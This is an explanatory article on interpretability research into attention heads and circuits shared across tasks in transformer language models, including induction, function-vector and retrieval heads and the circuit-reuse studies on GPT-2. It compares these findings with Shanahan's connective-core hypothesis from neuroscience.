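# Hub components shared across circuits in transformer language models

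## Circuits, hubs and the idea of a connective core

In research on transformer language models, a hub component is a part of the model that belongs to the circuits of many tasks. A circuit is the small portion of the model's computation that produces one behaviour, such as completing a repeated name or adding two numbers. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained models compute their answers, have traced circuits for many behaviours, and some components appear in more than one circuit.

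Circuits in a language model might share components just because those components are useful for many tasks, much as a programmer reuses a sorting routine. A more ambitious interpretation is that the shared components form a centre where specialised processes meet. Murray Shanahan proposed such a centre for the brain, which he called the connective core, while he was a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. Distinguishing the two interpretations requires some terms from both neuroscience and language model research.

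### How a transformer is put together

A GPT-style language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 96 in the case of GPT-3. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a block of neurons that transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. Circuit studies usually count one attention head or one whole MLP layer as a component.

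*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each position as a residual stream. Every component reads from the stream through a linear map, computes a result, and adds it back in. The final vector is therefore the original token vector plus everything the components added. The stream carries information between components but does no processing itself. A component in layer 3 can act directly on one in layer 40, and multiplying the earlier component's output weights by the later one's input weights shows how strongly the later one reads what the earlier one wrote.

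An attention head's work divides into where it copies from and what it copies. For position i the output is

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Wₒ Wᵥ xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the weight the head puts on that position, and the product Wₒ Wᵥ is a fixed matrix that determines which part of the information the head carries over and in what form. The weights A change with the text. The matrix does not. A head can thus do the same sort of copying in a poem and in a line of code while moving different content each time, which is already a reason to expect some reuse across tasks.

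The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A head often works in only 64 or 128 of them, so two heads can write to separate parts of the stream without interfering. Space is still scarce, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. Whatever a component adds stays there until another component removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space by reading a piece of information and writing its negative, which they compare to memory management. Their evidence came from the weights, and these components might delete information only under certain conditions. The possibility matters for any search for hubs because a component that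 clears space in the stream would be useful to many tasks.

### Circuits, features, patching and ablation

Elhage and colleagues studied toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers. Given the text "Mrs Dalloway went out. Mrs", one circuit in these models predicts "Dalloway". A head in the first layer marks the position of "Dalloway" with the information that "Mrs" came just before. A head in the second layer, working at the second "Mrs", finds the marked position and copies "Dalloway" into the prediction. The circuit consists of these two heads and the path between them through the residual stream. The second head is called an induction head. Induction heads developed only in models with at least two attention layers, as expected for a mechanism that takes two steps.

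A feature, which is a finer unit than a component, is a direction in the model's activations that tends to represent one thing. A feature for rain, for example, would activate strongly on text about rain in English or French. Researchers usually find features by training a sparse dictionary, a separate network that expresses each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very long list.

Researchers have to intervene on a component or feature to find out what it does. Patching replaces one activation with its value from a run on another input. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and again on "The capital of Italy is", then copies one head's output from the second run into the first. If the prediction changes from Paris to Rome, that head carries information about the country.

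Ablation is a cruder method that switches a component off to see which tasks the model can no longer do. Without its induction head, the toy model above should no longer come up with "Dalloway". Researchers ablate a component either by setting its output to zero or by fixing it at its average over many inputs, and the choice can decide the result. For example, if a head adds the same vector whatever the text, setting its output to zero may ruin performance on every task, because later layers came to depend on that vector during training. Fixing the output at its average would change nothing, since the head already adds that average on every input.

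### Shanahan's connective core

Shanahan began by asking how an animal brings everything it knows to bear on a situation it has never met. One of his examples is Betty, a New Caledonian crow that bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Betty apparently combined, for the first time, her experience of bending pliable things with her experience of getting food with tools. A brain made up of specialized parts has no obvious way to do this. Wiring every group of neurons to every other group would allow any combination, but it would take an impractical amount of wiring.

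Shanahan (2010), in *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, describes the kind of network that could implement the global workspace proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars. In Baars's theory, many specialist processes run in parallel and compete to influence a shared workspace, which then broadcasts its state to all of them. The regions of Shanahan's network form modules, with dense connections within them and few between them. Some regions, called connector hubs, carry most of the traffic between modules. These hubs and the links among them form the connective core, which receives influence from the whole network and spreads it back out.

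Two years later, in *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition*, Shanahan gave the core three roles. First, it broadcasts activity to much of the forebrain in a few steps, activating whichever processes are relevant without a central judge of relevance. Second, it couples processes that have no direct link, so that new combinations can form. Third, it is where coalitions, or temporary sets of processes that work together, compete. Shanahan hypothesized that the core gives all of its limited capacity to one coalition at a time, rather than sharing it fairly as a telephone network does, and that other coalitions cannot use the core to communicate until the winner breaks up.

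The book illustrates this with a commuter walking across Victoria Station in London. One coalition of processes steers him round a newspaper kiosk and past other people without entering the core, and he will remember none of it. Meanwhile, thoughts of an unfinished report and of a quarrel with his wife over breakfast compete for access to the core. The quarrel wins, and processes for memory, language and emotion all work on it until he decides to phone home and apologise. Then he meets a crowd outside the Underground entrance, and because habit can't deal with it, a new coalition takes over.

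In Shanahan's account, routine behaviour such as walking runs on direct connections between specialists and bypasses the connective core. A language model component that every task needs, even the most routine, is unlike a connective core in that respect.

The evidence for a connective core in the brain's wiring is fairly good. A human imaging study that Shanahan relies on divided the cortex into 66 regions, sorted them into six modules and found 12 connector hubs along the midline. His theory implied that clever birds should have a similar layout despite their very different brains. No complete wiring map of a bird brain existed, so he and a group of specialists in bird anatomy assembled one for the pigeon from scattered tracing studies, as he describes in *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity*. The resulting 2013 paper, *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*, reports a core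 of five interconnected hubs.

The inference from wiring to function is much less secure. Shanahan writes that having a core is "no guarantee of cognitive sophistication", and that brains may first have evolved one to save space and energy on connections. *Zen and the Art of Explaining the Mind*, a review of his book, argues more harshly that the workspace model would explain what animals and people can do only if somebody showed it generating those abilities, and that until then it remains a "promissory note". For language models, the connective core is therefore a borrowed hypothesis that still needs its own evidence.

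Part of the argument for a connective core also does not carry over to transformers. Shanahan's argument relies on the fact that one brain region can influence another directly only if a physical connection joins them. In a transformer, the residual stream already lets any component act on any later one at the same position, so the shortage of wiring that would favour a core in a brain does not arise in the same form. The stream as a whole is not a core in Shanahan's sense either, because nothing in its construction forces one coalition to shut out the rest. It reaches everything downstream and has limited capacity, but it only adds up what components write, and separate messages can occupy separate dimensions. If a transformer has such a core, it would have to consist of particular components or features, or some privileged part of the stream.

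### Three meanings of "hub"

Researchers use the word "hub" for at least three things:

- a part that many tasks use;
- a part with many connections in a graph, or one that lies on many of the short paths through it;
- a part that gathers content from specialised processes and broadcasts it back to them.

Circuit studies mostly identify hubs by comparing circuits across tasks. Shanahan identified hubs in brain wiring diagrams and argued that they integrate and broadcast information. Neither method establishes whether a component integrates information.

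A desktop computer's power supply is connected to most of the other parts, and games, spreadsheets and video calls all stop without it. Yet it carries no information about the game or the spreadsheet, and it would deliver the same voltages if the user swapped one for the other. Shanahan's account of influence explains why such a part does not qualify as a connective core. The simplest way one process can influence another is to turn it on or off, and a power supply does only this. Richer influence requires a range of distinct signals that affect their receivers in different ways. The receivers need not get identical signals or respond in the same way, so "broadcast" here does not require one message in a common code.

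In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated all 3,510 transistors in the processor of an early Atari games console. They removed the transistors one at a time to see whether the machine could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. The rest mattered to only one or two of the games. Nearly half the transistors were therefore necessary for every game, but this does not make them central components, nor are the transistors that only one game needed specialised for that game. The transistors implement simple operations such as adding two bits.

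Jonas and Kording attribute part of the problem to the choice of tasks. The three games place many of the same demands on a processor, and a test that isolated a single operation would have been more informative. Language tasks also overlap, since any two of them require the model to take in tokens, keep track of positions and produce a plausible next word. Components that do this shared work will look like hubs, however different the tasks seem to a human reader.

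Counting links can lead to a similar mistake. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) is a parable in which researchers who have never seen a computer measure the heat its parts give off. They call the central processor a "hub region" because its activity rises and falls with that of the memory, the display adapter or the disk controller, depending on the job. The processor happens to be important, but the same method would also pick out the power supply, whose load rises whenever the other parts work harder, and it would reveal nothing about what either part does.

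### Four questions for the evidence

Shanahan wrote the book and the article years before the first transformer, and he proposed no test for transformers. The four questions that follow are an interpretation of his hypothesis.

1. Do the same parts recur in the circuits of different tasks more often than chance would produce?
2. Do many tasks need those parts?
3. Do the parts carry content that belongs to the task, or do they only perform upkeep?
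4. Do they gather from, and send to, many specialised parts?

A connective core must first of all recur, with the same components appearing across tasks. Circuits can also share many components by chance. In a model with 100 components, two randomly drawn circuits of 50 components each would share 25 on average, while two circuits of 10 would share only one. The number of shared components is therefore hard to interpret without the sizes of the circuits. Even overlap clearly above chance would be weak evidence for a core, because Shanahan expects overlap in any case. He compares brain processes to groups of shoppers in a department store, where one person can belong to two groups at once and nobody can say exactly where a group ends.

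Ablation can test whether a model needs a component, but the results can mislead in both directions. The Atari chip shows that a part can be indispensable even though it does something simple. Shanahan notes that damage to part of the connective core is not always catastrophic, because several routes usually join any two regions. So a model that still works without a shared head might still have a core, with other routes through it. If routine behaviour bypasses the core, losing the core should hurt some tasks much more than others. Uniform damage across all tasks would look more like the loss of something every task depends on, such as a power supply.

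Whether a component carries content is the most useful question for distinguishing an integrating core from a power supply. Patching is the natural way to test this. If the component carries content, moving its output from one run to another, as with France and Italy, should change the answer correspondingly. If it adds the same constant to both runs, the answer should stay the same. A component that clears the residual stream is harder to classify. Its output varies with the text because it deletes whatever is there, so variation alone does not prove that it contributes to the answer.

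How much a component can gather and send depends on its layer. As the model processes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A component in the first layer has almost nothing to gather from, and one in the last layer has almost nowhere to send information except to the prediction itself. Only components in the middle layers have many others both before and after them. In the brain, by contrast, activity runs back and forth between regions until they settle, and it continues without outside stimulus, whereas a chatbot, as Shanahan remarks, is dormant until somebody types something. Graph measures of centrality can count a component's links, but they don't show what passes along them.

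The list has no separate question about competition, though competition is essential to Shanahan's account. A set of components could meet all four conditions and still let several coalitions through at once. Those components would be a shared means of exchanging content between specialists, which is much more than a power supply. They would still not be a connective core unless a direct test for a workspace also found that one coalition shut out the others.

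## Attention heads with one job across many tasks

Researchers can look for shared components without tracing a whole circuit. They pick one behaviour, write a test for it, and score every attention head in a model on that test. They then remove the top-scoring heads and measure which tasks the model gets worse at. If removing a head hurts performance on many tasks, that head is a candidate hub. This approach is limited because a head can score highly on a test for one behaviour but mostly do something else on ordinary text.

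### The induction head, step by step

The best-studied example is the induction head, the head that copied "Dalloway" in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. On the text "river glass seven river", it finds and predicts "glass" as follows:

1. At "glass", the earlier of the two heads, called a previous-token head, copies in "river" from the position just before.
2. At the second "river", the induction head computes a query, a vector that describes what to look for, and compares it with a key vector from each earlier position. The keys reflect what came before each token, so the best match is at "glass".
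3. The induction head copies "glass" from there, which raises its score as the next token.

These steps work for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help. The paper counts a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, which is called prefix matching, and also raises that token's score. The prefix-matching score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the correct token.

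The definition of an induction head covers only its behavior, which different mechanisms can produce. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position. The induction head then attends to the next position. Two heads with equal scores may therefore depend on different earlier heads.

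A high prefix-matching score alone also doesn't show that a head is an induction head. In a normally trained model with 128 heads, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found 12 whose prefix-matching scores rose above 80% early in training and then declined. Two of the ten highest scorers attended to the right position but lowered the correct token's score instead of raising it, so a survey that measured only attention would mistakenly count them as induction heads.

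### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to predict better by using earlier text, with no change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing the model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Loss is high when the model gave little probability to the token that came next. They followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

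In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The fall in loss between the two positions grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, which means that the correct token typically gets about one and a half times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period. The models also began making the mistakes that induction would cause. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and the models became worse at predicting "Potter" there.

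Two things can appear together because of some third change, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture. They let each head blend the key at position j with the key at the position before:

kⱼ ← σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1, learned for each head during training. The blend replaces the previous-token head, so induction needs only one layer. With this change, one-layer models showed the abrupt improvement, which they otherwise never do, and two-layer models showed it earlier.

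The most direct evidence came from ablations, which were limited to small models of up to six layers. In those without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues considered the ablations only suggestive for small models with MLP layers. They had no ablations for their full-scale models and described the evidence there as correlational. As a plausible alternative, they noted that larger models have room for other heads that build on the output of earlier heads. If those heads form in the same window, they could together contribute more to in-context learning than the induction heads do.

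Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model do more than copy. One with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 on random tokens also helps with translation. As the model processes a German sentence, this head attends to the English and French words whose translation should come next. Another head, with a score of 0.94, follows a made-up labeling rule. In a list where "July bird" has the label 0 and "blue pear" the label 3, it puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category, even though the words differ. The researchers chose these examples by hand and call them anecdotal. Still, both heads match the current text to earlier text and retrieve what followed, an operation that could serve many tasks.

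### Heads that carry the task

A few-shot prompt gives a model several worked examples and then a new case, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, early:". To answer "late", the model has to infer that the task is antonyms. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) searches for the heads that carry this information about the task.

They first averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. Then they shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and patched one head's average output into the model's run on the shuffled prompt. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer:

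score = P(correct | shuffled prompt, head set to its task average) − P(correct | shuffled prompt)

Todd and colleagues averaged this score over prompts and tasks. It measures a head's effect on the answer, which prefix matching does not. Each head's effect is small, at most about 5 percentage points in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They kept the top 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and about the same proportion in larger models, up to 100 heads in Llama 2 70B. They chose this share of about 2%, so it is not an estimate of how many heads carry tasks. The highest-scoring heads were fairly consistent from task to task, which makes them better hub candidates than heads found on only one task.

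Todd and colleagues added up the average outputs of the selected heads and called the result a function vector. When they added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts with no examples, GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in running text. After "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J normally continues with tulips and windmills, but with the country-to-capital vector it continues with Amsterdam. The vector had little effect on GPT-J for a few tasks, including synonyms and sentiment.

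The same heads output a different vector for each task, and each vector makes the model do something different. This is fairly good evidence that the heads carry information about the task rather than a generic signal that every task needs. Each vector is an average over many prompts, so it cannot contain the answer to any particular question. It must instead indicate which task to perform, while other components perform it. The vector's effect falls sharply when it is added in the later layers, as expected if later components have to act on it.

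Todd and colleagues also combined tasks by adding the vector for "copy the last item in a list" to the one for "give the capital of the first country" and subtracting the one for "copy the first item". GPT-J then gave the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of that task. This resembles the new combinations that Shanahan wanted a core to make possible, except that the researchers did the combining. The method failed on other tasks, such as translating the last word of a list into French, where the combined vector reached only 6%.

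Part of a head's average output may be unrelated to the task, because the prompts end in a colon and the head might write much the same vector at every colon. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) subtracts what the head would contribute at an average colon in a large body of text, then selects heads by the size of what remains. This correction is useful for studying hubs because it removes the constant part of a head's output.

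### Which heads few-shot learning needs

Adding a vector shows that these heads can set the task, while ablation tests whether the model depends on them. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave every head in 12 models an induction score and a function-vector score. The models were from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families and had 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For induction, they repeated a string of 50 random tokens and measured each head's attention to the token that should come next. For function vectors, they used Todd and colleagues' method. They selected the top 2% of heads on each score.

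The two sets hardly overlap. Seven of the 12 models had no head in both sets, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. In a model with 1,024 heads, each set has about 20 members, so 15% is three heads. Two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 of a head on average. An overlap of zero is therefore roughly what chance would produce, and it doesn't show that the two jobs exclude each other. In most models, the top heads for one job ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other. Todd and colleagues had found a similar mixture in GPT-J, where three of their ten heads also had fairly high prefix-matching scores, between 0.31 and 0.56.

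Because induction scores and function-vector scores are correlated, ablating induction heads also ablates some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt separated the two effects by ablating the top induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then doing the reverse. They set each ablated head's output to its average and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks that they had not used to score the function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as ablating the same number of random heads. Ablating the function-vector heads reduced it much more, and the difference grew with model size. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

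Olsson and colleagues had measured in-context learning differently, by comparing loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, and their claim partly holds on that measure. When Yin and Steinhardt used it, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew. Predicting the next word late in a document evidently relies on repetition more than answering a few-shot question does. Whether induction heads are behind most in-context learning therefore depends on how one defines the term, and for few-shot tasks in the larger of these models, the claim looks wrong.

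Induction heads and function-vector heads are also connected through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined, and they found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction helps these heads develop into function-vector heads, which later stop doing induction. Alternatively, the heads may do both jobs at the end of training, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention is divided. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads outside the top 2% for induction still reduces performance. But a head just outside the top 2% may still do a fair amount of induction, so the ablation does not rule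 out the alternative.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that fetch a fact from a long document. They hid a sentence, such as one advising visitors to San Francisco to "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and then asked the model about it. A head gets credit for a word of the answer if, as the model writes that word, the head attends most strongly to the same word in the hidden sentence. Its retrieval score is the fraction of the hidden sentence's tokens for which it gets credit, averaged over about 600 tests per model.

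Wu and colleagues counted heads with a score above 0.1 as retrieval heads. In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, including some with 34 billion parameters, 3% to 6% of heads qualified and 45% to 73% scored zero. Models trained further for chat or for longer documents kept largely the same retrieval heads. Some retrieval heads, including 12 in one version of Llama 2 7B, were active whatever the hidden sentence contained, while weaker ones responded only to certain phrases.

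When the researchers switched off the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads lowered the score much less. With some of the retrieval heads off, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With all of them off, it wrote fluently about some other attraction, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

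The damage extended to only some other tasks. In a version of Mistral 7B, removing retrieval heads lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23%. It also hurt performance on mathematics and general knowledge questions when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because each step has to refer back to the question. It made little difference when the model answered the same kinds of question directly. Shanahan's account predicts this uneven damage because routine behaviour bypasses the core, but a specialist that only copies text would produce the same pattern without a core.

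*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which is about optimising retrieval heads for long documents, still uses this scoring rule, including its requirement that the head attend to the token the model is writing. A head that helps find the right passage without copying from it would score zero, so the 3% to 6% may leave out some heads that contribute to retrieval.

### One set of heads or several specialists

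Retrieval heads and induction heads may overlap. Once a model has begun its answer with "eat a", the next word is the one that followed "eat a" in the document. A plain induction head would attend to that word and be counted as retrieving it. Only the start of the answer clearly requires a head that responds to the question. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but argue that retrieval heads, unlike induction heads, redirect information according to context. They did not measure how many heads belong to both sets.

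Another proposed specialist is the successor head, Gould and colleagues' name for a head that maps an item in an ordered series to the next one, such as Monday to Tuesday. Function vectors can set a similar task. With a "next item" vector, GPT-J answers "December" with "January" instead of repeating "December". Some heads could specify the task while a successor head carries it out, but the function-vector experiments do not identify the components that supply the answer. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues mention succession features in the output of attention layers. Those features are not tied to particular heads, so they are weak evidence for a dedicated successor head.

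The studies so far have found a few small groups of heads, each of which performs its own operation and is useful for many tasks. They properly compare only two of these groups, induction heads and function-vector heads, which are largely separate at the top of the rankings and related further down. This fits a set of separate tools better than a single core. Function-vector heads are the strongest candidates for a broader role, because their output changes with the task and later layers use it. But sending one signal about the task to the rest of the model is still some way from an exchange between many specialized components.

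### What the same heads do on ordinary text

All of these tests use artificial prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) instead examines heads from the company's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad range of text. The tool finds passages where a head is most active, shows where the head attends, and breaks the attention down into the features that produced it.

Induction heads in early layers often copy literally, but those in the middle layers match on looser similarities. When a line of verse ends with "gleam", one head that matches rhymes attends to the line break after "dream", because features for the shared vowel sound match. It then copies the line break, as a literal induction head would. Other heads match words across languages, antonyms, or the first items of two lists. The usual test for induction heads relies on repeated tokens, so it misses this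 kind of matching and underestimates how many tasks use induction.

A survey that counts shared components could mistake a second head for a hub. Earlier research had found that this head helps track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the parts of long words that the model has split, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of years, such as "1" and "776". They found that the head's internal activations during the three behaviours fall into separate clusters, which suggests that it does three unrelated jobs. Circuits for line breaks, spelling and dates could all include this head without any information passing between the three tasks.

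The answer selection head is the more interesting case for a connective core. Researchers knew it from multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct option and copies its label, but none of the passages that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. On dialogue and sentiment classification, it seemed to do the same thing in a more general form, matching content that earlier parts of the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to use such content. The features involved differ in each case and are nearly unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's weights map them close together. So one operation appears to serve many kinds of content, and it relies on marks written by other components. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single behaviour, but they have checked only a handful of examples and cannot yet state the behaviour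 precisely enough to test it on the rest.

Even a convincing controlled test may show only part of what a head does. Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends mostly between places and people. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of them is in another country. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. This suggests that the head finds the odd one out, but in ordinary text, many of the passages where it was most active did not clearly fit that description, and some had nothing to do with places.

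A single head may also be too small a unit. Jermyn and colleagues trained a dictionary of 100,000 attention features on an 18-layer model, in which each feature could draw on any combination of heads in a layer. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reproduce the layer equally well, and the features were harder for people to interpret. This suggests that some behaviours are spread across several heads. Luger and colleagues suspect the same but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model. If such behaviours are common, two tasks could share an operation even though no single head scores highly for it, and ablating heads one at a time would understate the operation's importance.

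## Circuits traced by hand: the same heads in different tasks

Researchers who survey single heads start with an operation, such as induction, and look for tasks that use it. Those who trace circuits start with one task and search backwards from the model's answer for every head that contributes to it, including heads that no survey would have tested. By tracing two tasks, they can check whether the circuits share heads and whether those heads interact in the same way. The best-known comparisons date from 2022 and 2023 and use versions of GPT-2, which are small by today's standards. Later work on larger models supports some of the conclusions and complicates others.

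### Path patching

When ordinary patching of a head changes the answer, the head may have affected the answer directly or by changing what a later head did. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to tell these apart. Path patching measures the effect of one head, the sender, on one receiver, which can be the final prediction or an input to a later head.

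Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary", and a second version with three unrelated names. Path patching works as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the other sentence and hold every other head at its saved output. Record the receiver's new value.
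3. Run the original sentence a last time with the receiver set to that value, let everything after it respond, and measure how much of its lead over "John" the answer "Mary" has lost.

Because step 2 holds the other heads fixed, the sender can affect the receiver only directly or through MLP layers. Researchers first use the prediction as the receiver and find the heads with the largest effects on it. They then use those heads as receivers and look for earlier heads that affect them. When the receiver is a head, they can target its query, which helps determine where the head attends, or its values, which determine what it copies.

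### The indirect-object circuit on one sentence

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task called indirect object identification. The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. It gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The correct name's logit is higher by 3.56 on average, and a gap of that size makes it about 35 times as probable as the other name.

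The circuit has 26 heads. The search for them ran backwards, but in the model the computation runs forwards:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads contribute the same information by attending to "went", the token after the first "John".
2. At the last token, "to", four inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John" and pick up this information. They write it into the queries of the mover heads.
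3. Three mover heads, also working at "to", copy whichever name they attend to into the prediction. The inhibition heads have turned them away from "John", so they attend mainly to "Mary".
4. Two negative mover heads also attend to the names, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from confident mistakes.

The inhibition heads could be passing on the name "John", its position, or both. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which the name, the position or both pointed the wrong way. The lead of "Mary" over "John" was close to

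lead ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

where P is 1 if the position is right and −1 if it is reversed, and T is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the reversed one. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself. With both reversed, the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The inhibition heads clearly carry content that belongs to the task, and most of it is a pointer to a place in the text.

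In this circuit, the induction heads supply a pointer that other heads use, rather than copying a token into the prediction as they usually do. The same head can thus belong to two circuits that use its output differently.

The circuit kept 87% of the full model's lead when averages replaced the outputs of all other heads, but that doesn't make the list of heads complete. When Wang and colleagues removed all three mover heads, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They included eight of these in the 26 as backup mover heads. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model as differently as possible, and found sets for which the two leads differed by up to 3.09. Evidently, components outside the circuit can perform much of its function.

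The circuit also contains no MLP layers, because the search considered only heads. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together left the model unable to do the task. Removing the first one alone also did harm, so it may be a component that many tasks need but that does nothing specific to this one, which a list of heads would omit.

### The same circuit for names and colors

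Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the indirect-object circuit with the circuit for Colored Objects, a task that doesn't involve names. The prompt gives a solved example, then describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one of them. GPT-2 Small did poorly on this task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads in 24 layers.

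Tracing the indirect-object circuit again in GPT-2 Medium revealed the same kinds of heads as in GPT-2 Small. The main difference is that negative mover heads in GPT-2 Small lower the score of the correct name, while the only active one in GPT-2 Medium attends to the second mention of the wrong name and lowers that name's score. This head had the largest effect of any head.

The Colored Objects circuit begins the same way. When the question mentions the pencil, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before. Content-gatherer heads at the last token then attend to the question and pass on which object it is about to the queries of the mover heads, which attend to the colors in the list and copy one into the answer. When Merullo and colleagues stopped three content-gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about chance for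 three colors. Doing the same to random heads in those layers gave 49.9%.

So in both tasks, the model detects a repetition and uses it to direct the mover heads. The repetition marks the name to avoid in one task and the object to look up in the other.

Merullo and colleagues compared the top 2% of heads at each stage of the search. The two circuits together contained 32 heads, and 25 of these belonged to both, a Jaccard overlap of 78%. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover head were only in the indirect-object circuit, and three content-gatherer heads were only in the Colored Objects circuit. The circuits therefore had 29 and 28 heads. Two random sets of those sizes would share

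29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1 heads

on average. Random sets are an easy comparison to beat, because heads that copy a word into the answer tend to be in the later layers whatever the task. But even if only half the heads in the model were eligible, chance would produce about four shared heads rather than 25.

The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need the same strategy as the name task, picking one item from several in the prompt. The result shows that two tasks can share most of a circuit, but not how much a typical pair shares. It also does not answer an objection critics raised in 2026, that the parts two tasks share may be parts every task needs.

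### Directing four heads

GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colors but chose the right one only about half the time. The inhibition heads, which might have ruled out the wrong colors, were active but spread their attention over all three, including the correct one. Patching them slightly increased the correct answer's lead, so they had been hurting the model's performance slightly.

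Merullo and colleagues then forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model still got right every question it had answered correctly before.

This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap. The overlap shows that the same heads matter for both tasks, but a head can matter to two tasks for unrelated reasons, like the line-break head in Claude Haiku 3.5. If the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works for any set of candidates, directing the inhibition heads at the wrong colors should turn the mover heads away from those colors. When the intervention did this on questions the model had already answered correctly, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the correct answer roughly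 tripled.

The rise in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers gave the model information about which colors were wrong. Directing only the negative mover head raised accuracy to 78.1%, as one might expect, since that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Directing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%. This result is more informative because those heads have too small a direct effect on the output to explain the gain, and the mover heads changed as predicted.

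None of these four heads was in the original Colored Objects circuit, so they lowered the measured overlap, yet they could perform their usual function when given the right input. Counting shared heads can therefore understate how much of a circuit two tasks could share.

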